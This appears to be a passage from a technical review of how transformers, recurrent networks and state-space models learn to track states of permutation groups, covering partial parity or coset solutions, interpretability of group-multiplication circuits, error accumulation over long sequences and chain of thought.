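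Mamba failed at parity in the earlier experiment with diagonal models, but that experiment tested it on longer lists than those used in training, while this one used the same lengths for training and testing. A running total of odd elements would be enough to determine parity here. Mamba's fixed-precision limit applies to both the class and the full state, so it can't explain why the models learned the class but not the full state.

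Two older recurrent networks with about the same number of parameters, the LSTM and the GRU, did learn to track the full state on these three groups in all 36 runs. The training lists therefore contain enough information to learn the full task, and a network of this size can represent a solution. In some runs, the network first tracked only coarser classes, as the next section describes.

### Five million updates

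To test whether the plateaus appeared only because training stopped too soon, Zhang and Li trained a four-layer transformer on S4 for five million updates, or 1.28 billion lists, about 67 times the standard amount. Its frontier ended at 9 and never exceeded 10. Beyond the frontier, the network predicted parity with 99.67% accuracy, but when it got the parity right, it predicted the correct state only 8.28% of the time. Its accuracy on the finer S3 classes never rose above 34.1%.

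Long training helped somewhat more on smaller groups. On the symmetries of a square, one network's frontier reached 37 after about three million updates, then fell to 21 by the end of training. Two networks trained on A4 improved at the earlier positions, but between positions 70 and 100 they were still right only 25% of the time.

Even the partial solution depended on the training length. The S4 network's accuracy on the full state was 4.43% at positions 101 to 128, which it never saw in training. Random guessing gives 4.17%, and knowing the parity should give 8.33%. If the network still guessed evenly within each parity class, it had lost most of its ability to track parity.

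### Do the learning signals cancel?

Training compares a network's prediction with the correct state and computes a gradient, which is used to change each weight to reduce the error. Even when a network guesses evenly among the states in a class, the gradient from each list still pushes it toward the correct one. Zhang and Li asked whether these gradients cancel when averaged over many lists.

For each list, they multiplied the first element by every member of the commutator subgroup in turn. This leaves the class of the product unchanged but makes each of the f members of that class the correct answer exactly once. They then isolated the part of the gradient that distinguishes members of the class. In an A4 network, the average of this part over the modified lists was strongest at position 5 and had fallen to 1.63% of that strength by position 40.

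The individual contributions hadn't vanished, but they pointed in conflicting directions. To measure this, the researchers took the part of each contribution that comes from the correct answers, then divided the length of the sum of these parts by the sum of their lengths. The ratio is 1 when all the parts point the same way and 0 when they cancel completely. At position 40, it was between 0.008 and 0.033 in nine networks trained on A4, SL(2,3) and S4.

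Suppose a class has two members, and training pushes up the first member's score on one list and the second member's score on a similar list. If every change in the weights affects the network's scores on both lists in the same way, the two updates cancel and the network can't learn to tell the two members apart.

Equal probabilities produce this cancellation only if the model's scores on different inputs also respond alike to changes in the weights. Suppose a model has one weight θ and its score for the answer "yes" is θx, where x is 1 when the answer is "yes" and −1 when it is "no". At θ = 0, the model gives both answers a probability of one half on every input. Increasing θ raises the score when the answer is "yes" and lowers it when the answer is "no". Both changes improve the prediction, so the gradients add up and the model learns.

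Zhang and Li tried to break the cancellation by changing the gradients during training but not the network's calculations. Rotating the gradients in opposite directions for paired lists gave no benefit, and the frontier ended at 13, as in the controls. In another experiment, they pushed the weights towards values that the same network reached later in ordinary training. This improved accuracy at some positions, and the gain persisted after they stopped pushing, but the frontier did not advance.

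It therefore remains unresolved whether cancellation is a cause. The measurements are also consistent with cancellation being only a symptom, because a network that processes the modified lists in nearly the same way would produce conflicting gradients no matter what made it insensitive to their differences.

### Comparison with 12-layer networks

The same partial solution occurs in larger models, at least temporarily. Zhang and Li trained three 12-layer networks from scratch on S3, using the Pythia-160M architecture from Li and colleagues' experiments. One learned parity first, which is the first phase of PAA. During that phase, it put at least 99% of the probability on the correct parity, spread almost evenly over the three states with that parity. Li and colleagues' PAA networks went on to learn the full state, but most of the four-layer networks never got past this phase.

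Networks that learn the state and its parity together don't follow the 1/f law. Beyond their frontier, they can assign high probability to a wrong answer and put only half the probability on the correct parity.

The amount of training data doesn't explain the difference between the two studies. Li and colleagues' networks processed 18 million lists, counting repeats, compared with about 19 million in the standard four-layer runs. But their networks were larger, with three times as many layers and about 50 times as many parameters, and some had been trained on text beforehand.

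To study depth more directly, Zhang and Li varied the number of layers in Pythia-160M and trained eight networks at each depth on S3. The table shows the results after 10,000 updates.

| Layers | Parameters (millions) | Median position where state accuracy first fell below 98% | Networks that learned parity first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 98.5 | 6.5 | 7 |
| 4 | 105.6 | 9 | 5 |
| 7 | 126.9 | 15 | 7 |
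| 12 | 162.3 | 39 | 7 |

Deeper networks tracked the exact state over longer prefixes, but most of them still learned parity first. The four-layer version, with more than 30 times as many parameters as the standard small network, still became unreliable around position 9, so extra parameters alone didn't make up for the lack of layers.

The smallest networks may fail to reach length 100 because they have too few layers. Four rounds of pairwise composition can cover 16 elements, and the S4 network that trained for five million updates stayed within that range. But 16 isn't a strict limit for four layers, since the four-layer network trained on the symmetries of a square reached position 37.

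It also doesn't explain why deeper networks stopped so early. Seven layers would be enough for the whole list, but the seven-layer networks became unreliable around position 15, at least at that stage of training. On S5, Zhang and Li trained 36 small networks at each of three depths for the full 74,219 updates. They classified 33 of the four-layer networks, 28 of the eight-layer ones and 31 of the 12-layer ones as parity-first, and none as tracking the state and parity together over a long prefix. At least one 12-layer S5 network in the study reached about 90% accuracy, so the task wasn't out of reach at that size.

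Circuit complexity doesn't explain the failure on S4 either, because S4 is solvable. Three or four layers may still be too few, since Liu and colleagues' construction for S4 uses seven. But nobody has shown that seven are necessary, so lack of depth is a possible but unproven explanation for the four-layer results.

The number of layers alone is unlikely to explain the results for S3 and A4. The same constructions need only four layers for these groups, yet four-layer networks settled at accuracies of 1/3 and 1/4. The constructions rely on a padding token and specially chosen weights, which the trained networks lacked, so they don't guarantee that these exact networks could represent a solution. Even so, a more plausible explanation is that networks learn to count each element much more easily than they learn the signed count or the scan that would give the full state.

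## How networks represent group elements internally

To track state, a network must store group elements as vectors and have a way to multiply them. The clearest evidence of how networks do this comes from those that multiply only two elements, taking a pair (a, b) as input and returning ab. S5 has only 14,400 such pairs, so researchers can check a network on every one.

The usual network for this task is small. Separate embedding tables turn a and b into vectors. Each neuron in a single hidden layer adds a contribution from a to one from b and applies a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0. A linear output layer then scores every possible answer. These networks typically memorize their training pairs first, then much later and quite suddenly start getting the held-out pairs right, a pattern called grokking.

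### Group elements as matrices

A matrix representation ρ assigns a matrix to each group element so that ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab). For S3, put the three cup positions at the corners of an equilateral triangle, with position 1 at (1, 0), position 2 at (−1/2, √3/2) and position 3 at (−1/2, −√3/2). Every permutation is then a rotation or reflection of the triangle, which a 2 × 2 matrix can describe. If points are row vectors, products still read from left to right. With a semicolon between rows, the two swaps from the cups example are:

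ρ(1 2) = [−1/2, √3/2; √3/2, 1/2]

ρ(2 3) = [1, 0; 0, −1]

Their product is [−1/2, −√3/2; √3/2, −1/2], which turns the triangle by 120° and takes corner 1 to corner 3. This is the matrix for (1 3 2), the correct product.

S3 has two other irreducible representations, meaning ones that don't split into smaller representations. The trivial representation assigns 1 to every permutation, and the sign representation assigns 1 to even permutations and −1 to odd ones.

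The trace of a matrix, the sum of its diagonal entries, gives a way to read out the answer. In the triangle representation it is 2 for the identity, −1 for the rotations and 0 for the swaps. The trace of ρ(a)ρ(b)ρ(c⁻¹) is therefore largest when c = ab. For (1 2)(2 3), the candidates score as follows:

| Candidate c | Triangle | Sign | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1 3 2) | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| e, (1 2 3) | −1 | 1 | 0 |
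| (1 2), (2 3), (1 3) | 0 | −1 | −1 |

### Do networks multiply matrices?

*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) proposes that trained networks do this calculation, with the embeddings looking up ρ(a) and ρ(b), the hidden layer multiplying them, and the output layer taking the traces. If so, the output scores should be weighted sums of traces from a few representations, the embeddings should consist of entries from those representations' matrices, and ρ(ab) should be recoverable from the hidden neurons.

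The paper's main S5 network fitted all three predictions. It used the sign representation and the four-dimensional "standard" representation, which is what remains of the 5 × 5 permutation matrices after removing the direction in which all five entries are equal. Traces from these two representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the scores, and keeping only that part of the scores lowered the test loss by 70%. The embedding tables had rank 17 out of a possible 120, with 16 dimensions for the entries of a 4 × 4 matrix and one for the sign.

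The researchers recovered the 4 × 4 matrix for ab from the hidden neurons with a mean squared error below 10⁻⁸. Removing this component raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, worse than the 4.79 expected from uniform guessing.

The description also held for six other groups and for small transformers, but the representations a network used varied between runs. Across 50 runs on S5, the sign and standard representations were the most common, and the six-dimensional one never appeared.

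Chughtai and colleagues' account is weakest at its middle step, matrix multiplication, because they didn't work out how ReLU neurons multiply two matrices. In the neurons devoted to the standard representation, ρ(ab) accounted for only 11.3% of the variance, while about 77% came from ρ(a) and ρ(b) separately.

### Following one object at a time

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment on S5 and S6 and explained the results differently. They found that a's contribution to a typical neuron takes only a few values, one for each coset of some subgroup, and that the same is true of b.

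Their example is easiest to read as a test of whether object 1 ends in position 5. The neuron adds one number from each column:

| Position k | If a sends object 1 to k | If b moves position k to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | −4 |
| 2 | 2 | −2 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | −2 | 2 |
| 5 | −4 | 4 |

The two numbers cancel if and only if both columns use the same k, in which case ab sends object 1 to position 5. If a sends object 1 to position 2 and b fills position 5 from position 4, the sum is 4. This activates the neuron, and the output layer lowers the scores of all permutations that send object 1 to position 5.

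If b instead fills position 5 from position 1, the sum is −2 and the ReLU outputs zero, just as it would for a match. A second neuron with all signs reversed can detect these mismatches. There are 25 such tests, one for each combination of object and final position, and together they identify every element of S5. Other neurons test parity in a similar way or use different subgroups.

This account predicts that a network should keep working without the neurons that don't follow cosets. In 126 of 128 S5 networks, removing them left accuracy unchanged, and in the other two it fell to 99% and 98%. The account also predicts that replacing the ReLU with the absolute value should help, because a neuron would then be inactive only when its two inputs cancel. Stander and colleagues made this change without retraining, and the average loss fell from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³. Reversing the sign of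 both inputs did no harm, but reversing only one reduced accuracy to zero.

They found no sign of matrix multiplication, except for the one-dimensional sign representation, and argued that traces appear in the output only because the network counts shared cosets. This is easy to check for the standard representation. The number of objects that ab and c send to the same place equals the number that abc⁻¹ leaves in place, which is the trace of a 5 × 5 permutation matrix, or the standard trace plus 1. A network that checks objects one at a time can therefore produce the same scores as one that multiplies matrices, so the scores alone don't show which method a network uses.

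### A joint explanation and its accuracy bounds

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found structure that connects the two accounts. It is based on a set of vectors that a representation only rearranges. For the triangle representation of S3, one such set is the triangle's three corners. For the standard representation of S5, it is five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions, one for each position.

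Projecting the five vectors onto a fixed direction gives each position a number, such as 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 in the table above. The number at the position object 1 reaches is a combination of entries of the representation matrix. It depends only on where object 1 goes, so it is also constant on cosets. Wu and colleagues proved that any function with both properties comes from such a projection.

In a complete circuit, every pair of vectors has a neuron and all the neurons use the same direction. This fills the gap left by the matrix account. Five tests apply to each candidate answer c, one for each object. If c = ab, all five sums are zero. If c is wrong, the sums still add up to zero, because each position's number appears once with a plus and once with a minus. But if the five numbers differ, the sums aren't all zero, so at least one is positive and passes through the ReLU. The circuit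 therefore lowers the score of every wrong answer without lowering the score of the right one.

The account also explains why networks often learn the standard representation but less often learn the version multiplied by the sign of the permutation, although both have four dimensions. The smallest suitable set of vectors for the standard representation has five members, so the circuit needs 25 neurons. The smallest set for the sign-multiplied version has ten, so its circuit needs 100 of the 128 neurons in Chughtai and colleagues' hidden layer.

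Wu and colleagues then turned their explanation into a guarantee of accuracy. Their program builds an idealized network that follows the explanation exactly. This network is so symmetric that testing one input pair is enough to test them all. The program also bounds how far the real network's scores can differ from the idealized ones. If a difference that large could not change the highest-scoring answer for a pair, the real network is certain to get that pair right.

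For 45 of 100 networks trained on S5, the program guaranteed at least 95% accuracy, in about a third of the time it takes to check every pair. The average guarantee was 50.4%, because most of the other networks got a bound of zero. On inspection, many of those with a zero bound used several directions instead of one or lacked neurons for some pairs of vectors. A similar program based only on cosets never guaranteed accuracy above 0%.

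That bound of zero doesn't refute the coset account, because the choices made in turning an informal explanation into a bound may be too pessimistic. But the interventions are also weaker evidence for the account than they seem, because Wu and colleagues got results in the same direction when they repeated them on a network that they knew it couldn't describe. The joint account is the best supported of the three, although it yields a certificate for fewer than half of the networks.

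### What changes with longer sequences

*Sequential Group Composition* extends this analysis to a network that receives k elements at once and must output their product. It proves that a two-layer network starting from tiny weights learns one irreducible representation at a time. Most neurons are inactive at first and slowly align with whichever representation would reduce the remaining error most. A subset of them then grows quickly, the loss drops, and the process repeats.

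The next representation to be learned is the one with the highest value of

‖x̂[ρ]‖^(k+1) / (Cn)^((k−1)/2)

Here n is the dimension of ρ, C is 1 for real representations and 2 for complex ones, and ‖x̂[ρ]‖ measures how strongly the input encoding contains ρ. With the usual encoding, in which each element has its own coordinate, this strength is the same for every non-trivial representation, so those with the lowest dimension come first. In S3, the sign's advantage over the triangle representation is a factor of 2^((k−1)/2), which is only 1.4 for two elements but 16 for nine. This helps explain why Chughtai and colleagues, who used two elements, saw no strict order by dimension.

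The one-dimensional representations carry exactly the information in the abelianization, which includes parity. The theorem therefore seems to predict the partial solutions in the previous section. But it assumes a two-layer network with a polynomial activation, squared error and vanishingly small initial weights. A standard transformer meets none of these conditions.

Zhang and Li tested the link with transformers trained on S3 × C3, which combines S3 with addition modulo 3, and matched the scores from the formula. The networks still learned the C3 part accurately but only parity from the S3 part, so the formula alone doesn't determine what a transformer learns.

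The same theory shows why depth matters. To multiply two numbers, a network with a squaring activation can use the identity

xy = [(x + y)² − (x − y)²] / 4

For k numbers, the paper's construction adds terms for all 2^k choices of sign. By its formula, 108 hidden neurons are enough for two elements of S3, 2,640 for four and about 1.2 million for eight. Some exponential growth is unavoidable in general for these two-layer networks.

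A recurrent network can use the same two-element multiplier at every step, so 108 neurons are enough to compose S3 sequences of any length. A deep network can arrange copies of the multiplier in a tree, which takes about log₂ k layers for a sequence of k elements. Both networks can process each representation separately.

These constructions don't show that training produces such solutions. The paper's evidence for recurrent networks comes from products of two cyclic groups, where the order of composition doesn't matter. The trained networks learned the representations one by one and mostly kept them separate in their recurrent weights.

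### Classes that only a step-by-step update can carry

Zhang and Li also followed their GRUs and LSTMs during training. They closely examined 18 runs on A4, S4 and the symmetry group of the square. In 15 of these runs, the network passed through a stage in which it had learned only the abelianization class. These stages were short, with a median of 200 updates.

On A5, such a stage would be useless because all 60 states belong to one class. Three GRUs and three LSTMs still went through a stage with about 1/3 accuracy, as expected from identifying a class of three states and guessing within it. In this stage, the network tracks the positions of two particular objects. They can occupy 5 × 4 = 20 pairs of positions, and each pair leaves three even arrangements of the other objects. The classes are the right cosets Hq of the three-element subgroup H that fixes both objects.

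The networks' mistakes support this reading. A wrong prediction p is in the same class as the true state q when pq⁻¹ is in H, which held for about 97% of errors on average. The reversed product, q⁻¹p, was in H only 9.8% of the time, close to the 10% that group theory predicts for such errors.

As with cup C in the first section, a step-by-step update can maintain these classes, but no rule can combine the summaries of separate stretches. Suppose the summaries of g and h always determine the summary of gh, and some element n has the same summary as the identity e. Then, for every g, gng⁻¹ has the same summary as geg⁻¹, which is e. The elements that share a summary with e therefore form a normal subgroup. A5 has only two normal subgroups, the identity alone and the whole group, so a summary that can be combined this way determines either the full product or nothing about it. A scan could still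 update the class if it kept the later half's full product, but it would already have solved the harder problem for that half.

Zhang and Li checked five four-layer transformers 7,430 times during training on S5 and never found classes from a non-normal subgroup, but the recurrent networks did form such classes. All three GRUs learned parity first, then the position of one object, then that of a second. One LSTM skipped parity and began with the position of a single object.

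Transformers can also form classes from a non-normal subgroup when they are trained with feedback. Zhang and Li trained some on S4 with feedback from the last layer at one position to the first layer at the next. With four rounds of feedback, one of three seeds produced these classes, and did so again when they repeated the run. The other two seeds did not.

### A dodecahedron in the hidden state

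To find where the A5 networks store the class, Zhang and Li averaged a layer's recurrent state over all positions with the same class. They then looked for the directions in which the 20 averages differ most. Three directions were enough in four of the networks, and seven were enough in the other two, both LSTMs. The GRUs' layers have 510 dimensions.

To test these directions, they took two sequences that were in different classes at position 50. They replaced the first sequence's state components along these directions with those of the second, the donor, and then continued with the first sequence's remaining 50 inputs. If the directions carry the class, later predictions should follow the class that the donor would have reached with those inputs.

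Replacing only these directions made 90.0–99.9% of predictions match the donor's class, depending on the network and the time in training. Replacing the layer's whole state raised this by at most 2.5 percentage points. When the researchers replaced everything except these directions, 89.1–99.9% of predictions still matched the recipient's class. As a control, they inserted random states of the same size in two networks, and agreement with the donor fell to 4–6.5%, about the 5% expected by chance.

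In the four networks with three directions, the 20 averages lie almost exactly at the vertices of a regular dodecahedron. The rotations of a dodecahedron form the group A5, and three is the smallest number of dimensions in which A5 can act without leaving everything fixed. The subgroup H consists of the rotations about an axis through two opposite vertices. These rotations leave a vector on that axis fixed, and the full set of 60 rotations moves it to 20 positions, one for each coset of H.

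Such vectors also appear in the two-element networks. Wu and colleagues found an icosahedron in the weights of a network trained on A5. Each of the icosahedron's 12 vertices is fixed by a five-element subgroup. Li and colleagues found a triangular prism in transformers trained on S3. The prism resembles a combination of the sign representation, which gives one direction, and the triangle representation, which gives three corners.

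The two LSTMs with seven directions combine a three-dimensional part with a four-dimensional one. The four-dimensional part mostly encodes the position of one object, as five roughly evenly spaced points. Transferring either part alone moved the class in only 16–21% of predictions, but transferring both moved it in more than 99%.

Each input turns the dodecahedron formed by the class averages by the matching rotation, with a relative squared error of about 0.2% or less. Individual states follow the rotations less closely, but their deviations from the class average shrink at each step to about 36–60% of their previous size, so the network partly corrects its errors.

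The results come from six runs at learning rates that worked. At a higher rate, GRUs on A5 stayed below 4% accuracy after 40,000 updates. The networks in the six runs were also only partway through training, so the dodecahedron shows how they store 20 classes, not how a fully trained network stores all 60 states.

### Little comparable evidence from state-space models

No published experiment appears to have transferred a group state between sequences inside Mamba or a DeltaNet-type model. For Mamba-2, Zhang and Li report only accuracies. Siems and colleagues have looked most closely inside a DeltaNet-type model. In a network trained on S4, they found pairs of reflections acting in about three dimensions. They inferred this from the network's parameters and keys, and did not change the state to test whether the predictions changed to match.

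Researchers have the tools for such a test, but they have used them on other tasks, none of which requires composing updates whose order matters. *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models* (2025) replaces internal activations in several architectures, including Mamba, to find out how they look up the value stored with a key. *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* (2026) studies a similar recall task and finds that Mamba's hidden state looks uninterpretable, but that projecting it onto the vocabulary reveals the stored pairs. *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) changes the behaviour of Mamba language models by intervening on small subspaces.

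Finding one set of components that affects a prediction may not settle the question either. *A Circuit, Not The Circuit* (2026) examines how Mamba's gates respond unusually strongly to boundary tokens such as line breaks. It finds that more than one set of heads in Mamba-2 can account for the effect.

Linear recurrent models should be easier to test than GRUs. In a one-layer model, the transition matrices depend only on the tokens, so changing the state doesn't alter them. An experimenter could replace the state's components in the three dimensions that Siems and colleagues identified, calculate exactly how the change should evolve, and check whether the model's answers change as predicted.

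## Longer sequences, sparser supervision and written-out states

Most of the experiments so far train networks with a correct answer at every position and test them on lists like those in the training data. A network that had learned a general rule for composing permutations would also handle longer lists, and could have learned it from fewer answers.

### Separate solutions for separate lengths

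A network that applies one update rule at every step can use what it learns from short lists on long ones. *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* tests for this by measuring how many training lists a network needs. The main task is adding lists of up to 30 numbers modulo m, with values of m from 2 to 100. For each set-up, the researchers searched for the smallest training set with which at least one of 15 runs succeeded on new lists of the same kind. The search took more than 200,000 training runs.

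They compared a six-layer transformer with two single-layer recurrent networks, an LSTM and a linear model called Dense-SSM, whose full transition matrix depends on the token. In one format, the networks gave only the final sum. In another, they gave the running sum at every position, as in most permutation experiments. In the third, chain of thought, they read the whole list and then wrote out the running sums one at a time, with each written sum becoming part of the input.

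The table shows how many lists the networks needed for addition modulo 5 when the length varied from 2 to 20.

| Network | Answer at every position | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 2 million | 1,700 |
| LSTM | 80 | 68,100 |
| Dense-SSM | 10 | not learned |

Chain of thought suits the transformer, which can look back at any number in the list. A recurrent network has to hold the whole list in its state before it starts writing. When trained only on the final sum, the transformer failed even on parity at this length, while the LSTM needed 64 lists and Dense-SSM needed 38.

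Longer lists contain more answers, so a network should learn more from each one. With an answer at every position, Dense-SSM needed 24 lists when the maximum length was 5 and 10 when it was 20. With chain of thought, the number of lists the transformer needed rose from 148 to 1,700 over the same increase in length.

To measure how much learning carried over between lengths, the researchers trained a separate network for each length from 2 to 10 and added up the lists they needed. They divided this total by the number of lists that a single network needed to learn all nine lengths. A ratio above 1 means that training on one length helps with others. Transformers with chain of thought scored 0.28, so the nine separate networks together needed just over a quarter of the single network's data. In the other formats, transformers scored about 1 or less. Mamba scored slightly higher than transformers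 in those formats, but far lower than the LSTM or Dense-SSM. The same patterns appeared on S5.

The researchers conclude from the amount of data needed that transformers learn largely separate solutions for each length. They did not look inside the networks. With chain of thought, part of the difficulty may be finding the right input. To write the fifth sum, the network needs the fifth number, which is further back when the list is longer. Learning a single distance is therefore enough only if the network trains on a single length.

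Tests on lists twice as long as any in training fit this conclusion. The transformers scored close to chance in every format. The LSTM and Dense-SSM usually got perfect scores if they had trained with an answer at every position.

### How errors build up in a recurrent state

Even a network that applies the same rule at every step can fail on long lists, because learned weights are rarely exact. DeltaNet can swap two entries of its state exactly, but only when β = 2. At β = 1.99, each swap also shrinks the difference between the two entries by 1%. After 100 swaps, 37% of the difference is left, and after 500, less than 1% is left.

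A layer with a linear update can't correct errors in its state. Suppose it stores the order of three cups as (1, 2, 3), and an error changes this to (1.1, 1.9, 3). Swapping the first two entries twice should give (1, 2, 3), but it gives (1.1, 1.9, 3) again.

*Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics* proves a general version of this for layers with updates of the form h → Ah + b. If the product of a list of inputs is the identity, and the layer returns the vector for every state exactly to itself after those inputs, then it also preserves the differences between those vectors. An error in the direction of any of these differences therefore survives unchanged. A nonlinear update could instead pull each entry towards the nearest whole number.

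In a trained linear layer, each pass through such a list can add a small error. If the errors all point the same way, the total error grows in proportion to the number of passes. For example, if neighbouring states are 1 apart and each pass moves the vector 0.002 towards one of them, the vector is halfway there after 250 passes.

The same study trained models on lists of up to 60 elements and tested them on up to 1,000. For one-layer and then two-layer models, the table gives the longest length at which the best of 81 runs reached at least 90% accuracy. A dash means the model didn't master the training lengths, and 60 means it mastered them but failed at 100. The token-gated RNN's gates depend only on the current input, so its update is linear in the state. The last two recurrent networks are nonlinear.

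| Model | Parity | Addition modulo 6 | S3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | – / 60 | – / 60 | – / – |
| Negative Mamba | 1000 / 1000 | 100 / 200 | 100 / 200 |
| Gated DeltaProduct | 1000 / 1000 | 400 / 200 | 400 / 200 |
| Token-gated RNN | 1000 / 700 | 300 / 400 | 500 / 1000 |
| tanh RNN | 1000 / 1000 | 1000 / 1000 | 1000 / 1000 |
| State-gated RNN | 1000 / 1000 | 1000 / 1000 | 1000 / 1000 |
| Transformer | 60 / 60 | 60 / 60 | – / – |

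The nonlinear networks reached 1,000 on every task with all three random seeds. The linear models did well mainly on parity. Parity has only two states, so an error can flip back and forth at each swap without ever becoming large enough to matter. On S3, the best two-layer token-gated RNN also reached 1,000, but the average over three seeds was 467. One-layer Negative Mamba reached 100 on S3, although a single diagonal layer can't track S3 at every length.

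To see whether the networks correct errors, the researchers added noise to the state after 20 elements of an S3 list and compared the result with an undisturbed run. In the tanh RNN, the difference shrank to about five millionths of its original size by position 1,000. In Gated DeltaProduct, it shrank only to 44% of its original size. In the token-gated RNN, it had grown 400 billion times larger by position 500, but the network was still accurate there because the distances between its states had also grown.

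The size of the errors therefore matters only relative to the gaps between states. The researchers measured the spread of vectors for the same state and compared it with the smallest gap between the average vectors of any two states. Across 107 runs on S3, the position where the spread reached half the gap predicted the length at which the model failed, with a correlation of 0.87 on logarithmic scales. By the time a model failed, the spread was typically about as large as the gap.

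Some nonlinear operations don't help with state tracking. A simple RNN tracked S3 on sequences up to length 1,000 when its nonlinearity was tanh, ReLU or sorting the entries in pairs, but it didn't learn the task when the only nonlinear step was rescaling the whole state to a fixed norm. Rescaling affects almost all directions alike, so it can't pull the state towards particular points.

*A Held-Out Transition-Pair Falsifier for Long-Horizon Non-Abelian State Tracking* (Lee, 2026) reports success at a much greater length. Lee trained a recurrent model on lists of eight elements from S3 × S3, a solvable group of 36 elements, and tested it on lists of 1,048,576. Each input was one of four generators, two for each copy of S3. In the training lists, a particular generator from the first copy never appeared next to a particular one from the second, but every test list contained this pair side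 by side in both orders. A model that had only memorized the effects of neighbouring pairs would therefore fail. Lee's model gave the correct final state for all 250 test lists, and did so again when the withheld pair came from the same copy of S3 and didn't commute.

This is weaker evidence of learning than it may seem. The model has a built-in associative rule for combining updates, and it rounds its final state to the nearest group element. Extra training signals teach it what each generator does and that repeating a generator enough times gives the identity. Once the model represents the four generators accurately enough, it can handle unseen pairs and longer lists without learning anything new. Lee doesn't disclose the internal form of the state, so other researchers can't rebuild the model from the paper.

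The comparison models, including a GRU, stayed near chance, but they trained on only 200 lists for five passes and without the extra signals. They also did no better than guessing on a simpler task with six possible answers. Zhang and Li's experiments show that GRUs learn such tasks with more training.

### Learning from print statements

Programs rarely display all their variables after every line. *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* turns permutation lists into transcripts of Python sessions, in which each command rearranges some variables and an occasional print statement shows some of their values. The network learns by predicting the next token, like an ordinary language model, so only the printed values provide direct supervision on the state.

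The pretrained transformer Qwen3-0.6B lost track of S5 when prints became rarer, even when each command was a simple swap. It didn't learn the version with arbitrary permutations of five variables.

The researchers then trained three models with 280 million parameters from scratch on that harder version: a transformer, a DeltaNet with β up to 1, and a DeltaNet with β up to 2. The training transcripts had 8 to 64 commands, with one to eight commands between prints. On transcripts with 128 commands and a print after every 16, only the DeltaNet with β up to 2 tracked the state reliably, and it did so with all five random seeds.

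A DeltaNet layer makes at most one swap per token, and rearranging five variables can take up to four swaps. A line of code that rearranges them is many tokens long, so it has enough tokens for those swaps, as in Grazzi and colleagues' test with four tokens per permutation.

Most of the tracking seems to depend on one head in layer 12. Its β was consistently about 2, and its keys occupied far fewer dimensions than those of the other heads. Gradually restricting β to at most 1 in one head of that layer at a time lowered accuracy only for this head, so the model needs this head's reflections to track the variables.

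### When the code doesn't show what happened

In these transcripts, every command shows exactly how the variables move. Real code may branch on a random number or on data from outside the program, and a model may skip a long loop and estimate its effect. The model can then at best keep a belief, meaning a probability for each possible state.

Suppose a program swaps c and d with probability 0.3. It then repeatedly swaps a and b with probability 0.5 and prints a, and every printed value shows that a and b are in their original order. The printed values give no information about c and d, so the correct belief about their order remains 0.7 original and 0.3 swapped.

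A linear layer can store a weight for each arrangement of the variables, starting with 0.7 and 0.3. The random swap moves half of each weight to the arrangements in which a and b have changed places. The print rules those arrangements out, so the layer sets their weights to zero, leaving 0.35 and 0.15. The ratio is still correct, but the weights halve in every round. After about 150 rounds, they are too small for a 32-bit number to represent, so the ratio is lost.

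A nonlinear recurrence can divide the weights by their total after each print, which returns them to 0.7 and 0.3. A linear layer can't do this, because the total depends on the state. It also can't add the missing weight back, because the amount each arrangement needs depends on the state, while the vector a linear layer adds depends only on the current input.

A more compact method stores the probability that each variable holds each value, which takes 25 numbers for five variables instead of 120. When the program prints a variable, the layer can write a 1 in the entry for that variable and its value. This works if the prints regularly cover every variable and value. But *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* constructs a sequence in which the prints never refresh one entry, which halves in every round.

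These examples show that two natural ways of storing a belief fail, but they don't prove that every linear layer must fail. In principle, a linear layer could treat each possible belief, rounded to finite precision, as one state of a finite automaton. But with ten variables and ten levels for each probability, the automaton would have about 10^81 states. The paper doesn't report experiments with uncertain commands, so it is unclear how soon trained linear models would run into the problem.

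### Why writing the state down helps

A transformer that computes each state from the previous one uses one layer per update and eventually runs out of layers. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* points out that repeating the layers only delays this, because each update still moves the state up a layer.

With chain of thought, the network writes the running product as a token, which its first layer can read at the next step. The network then only has to multiply that product by one more element, which for a group of 60 elements means a table of 3,600 entries. A 12-layer network that writes 100 products passes through 1,200 layers in total. Because this number grows with the length of the list, the limit on fixed-depth transformers no longer applies.

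Writing out the products is slow because the network has to produce them one after another, whereas a scan handles 100 elements in seven parallel rounds. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* also argues that a model shouldn't need written reasoning for inferences that people make automatically.

A model may also fail to use what it has written. In one example from the same paper, Gemini 3 Thinking plays a number-guessing game with a user. The model writes in its reasoning that it has chosen 42, but when the user guesses 42, it replies "lower".

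### Neurons for each state

In *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025) tested this method on three groups with 60 elements: Z60, A4×Z5 and A5. They trained one-layer models separately for each list length, which ranged from 5 to 100 elements. The transformer with chain of thought and an LSTM both learned all three groups at every length. A transformer with pause tokens, which give it extra positions but no written states, failed on longer lists. This fits He and colleagues' result on filler tokens.

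To check whether the network relied on the written states, the researchers divided each group's elements into subsets. Each training list drew from only one subset, while the test lists mixed subsets. The transformer still scored perfectly, but the LSTM did not. A shortcut based only on the combinations of inputs seen in training would have failed on the mixed lists.

The researchers then used activation patching on a 12-layer GPT-2 model trained on A5 and found that its predictions depended mainly on feedforward layers, especially the last few. The final feedforward layer contributed 72% of the increase in the correct answer's score.

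At each step, the answer depends on the previous product and the next element. Exactly 60 of the 3,600 possible pairs lead to any given answer. Zhang and colleagues could match 90% of the neurons in the last feedforward layer to a particular answer, and 15.5% matched their answer's 60 pairs perfectly. Inputs that led to the same state activated almost the same neurons, while inputs that led to different states activated almost entirely different ones. Scores for these two properties averaged 0.991 out of 1.

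They conclude that the network contains a finite automaton. The neurons show that the network discards how it reached a state. But any accurate network might group its inputs by answer in the last feedforward layer, because that layer acts almost directly on the output. The result also doesn't establish how the network multiplies the two elements. And the automaton is partly outside the network, since the written text carries the state from one step to the next.

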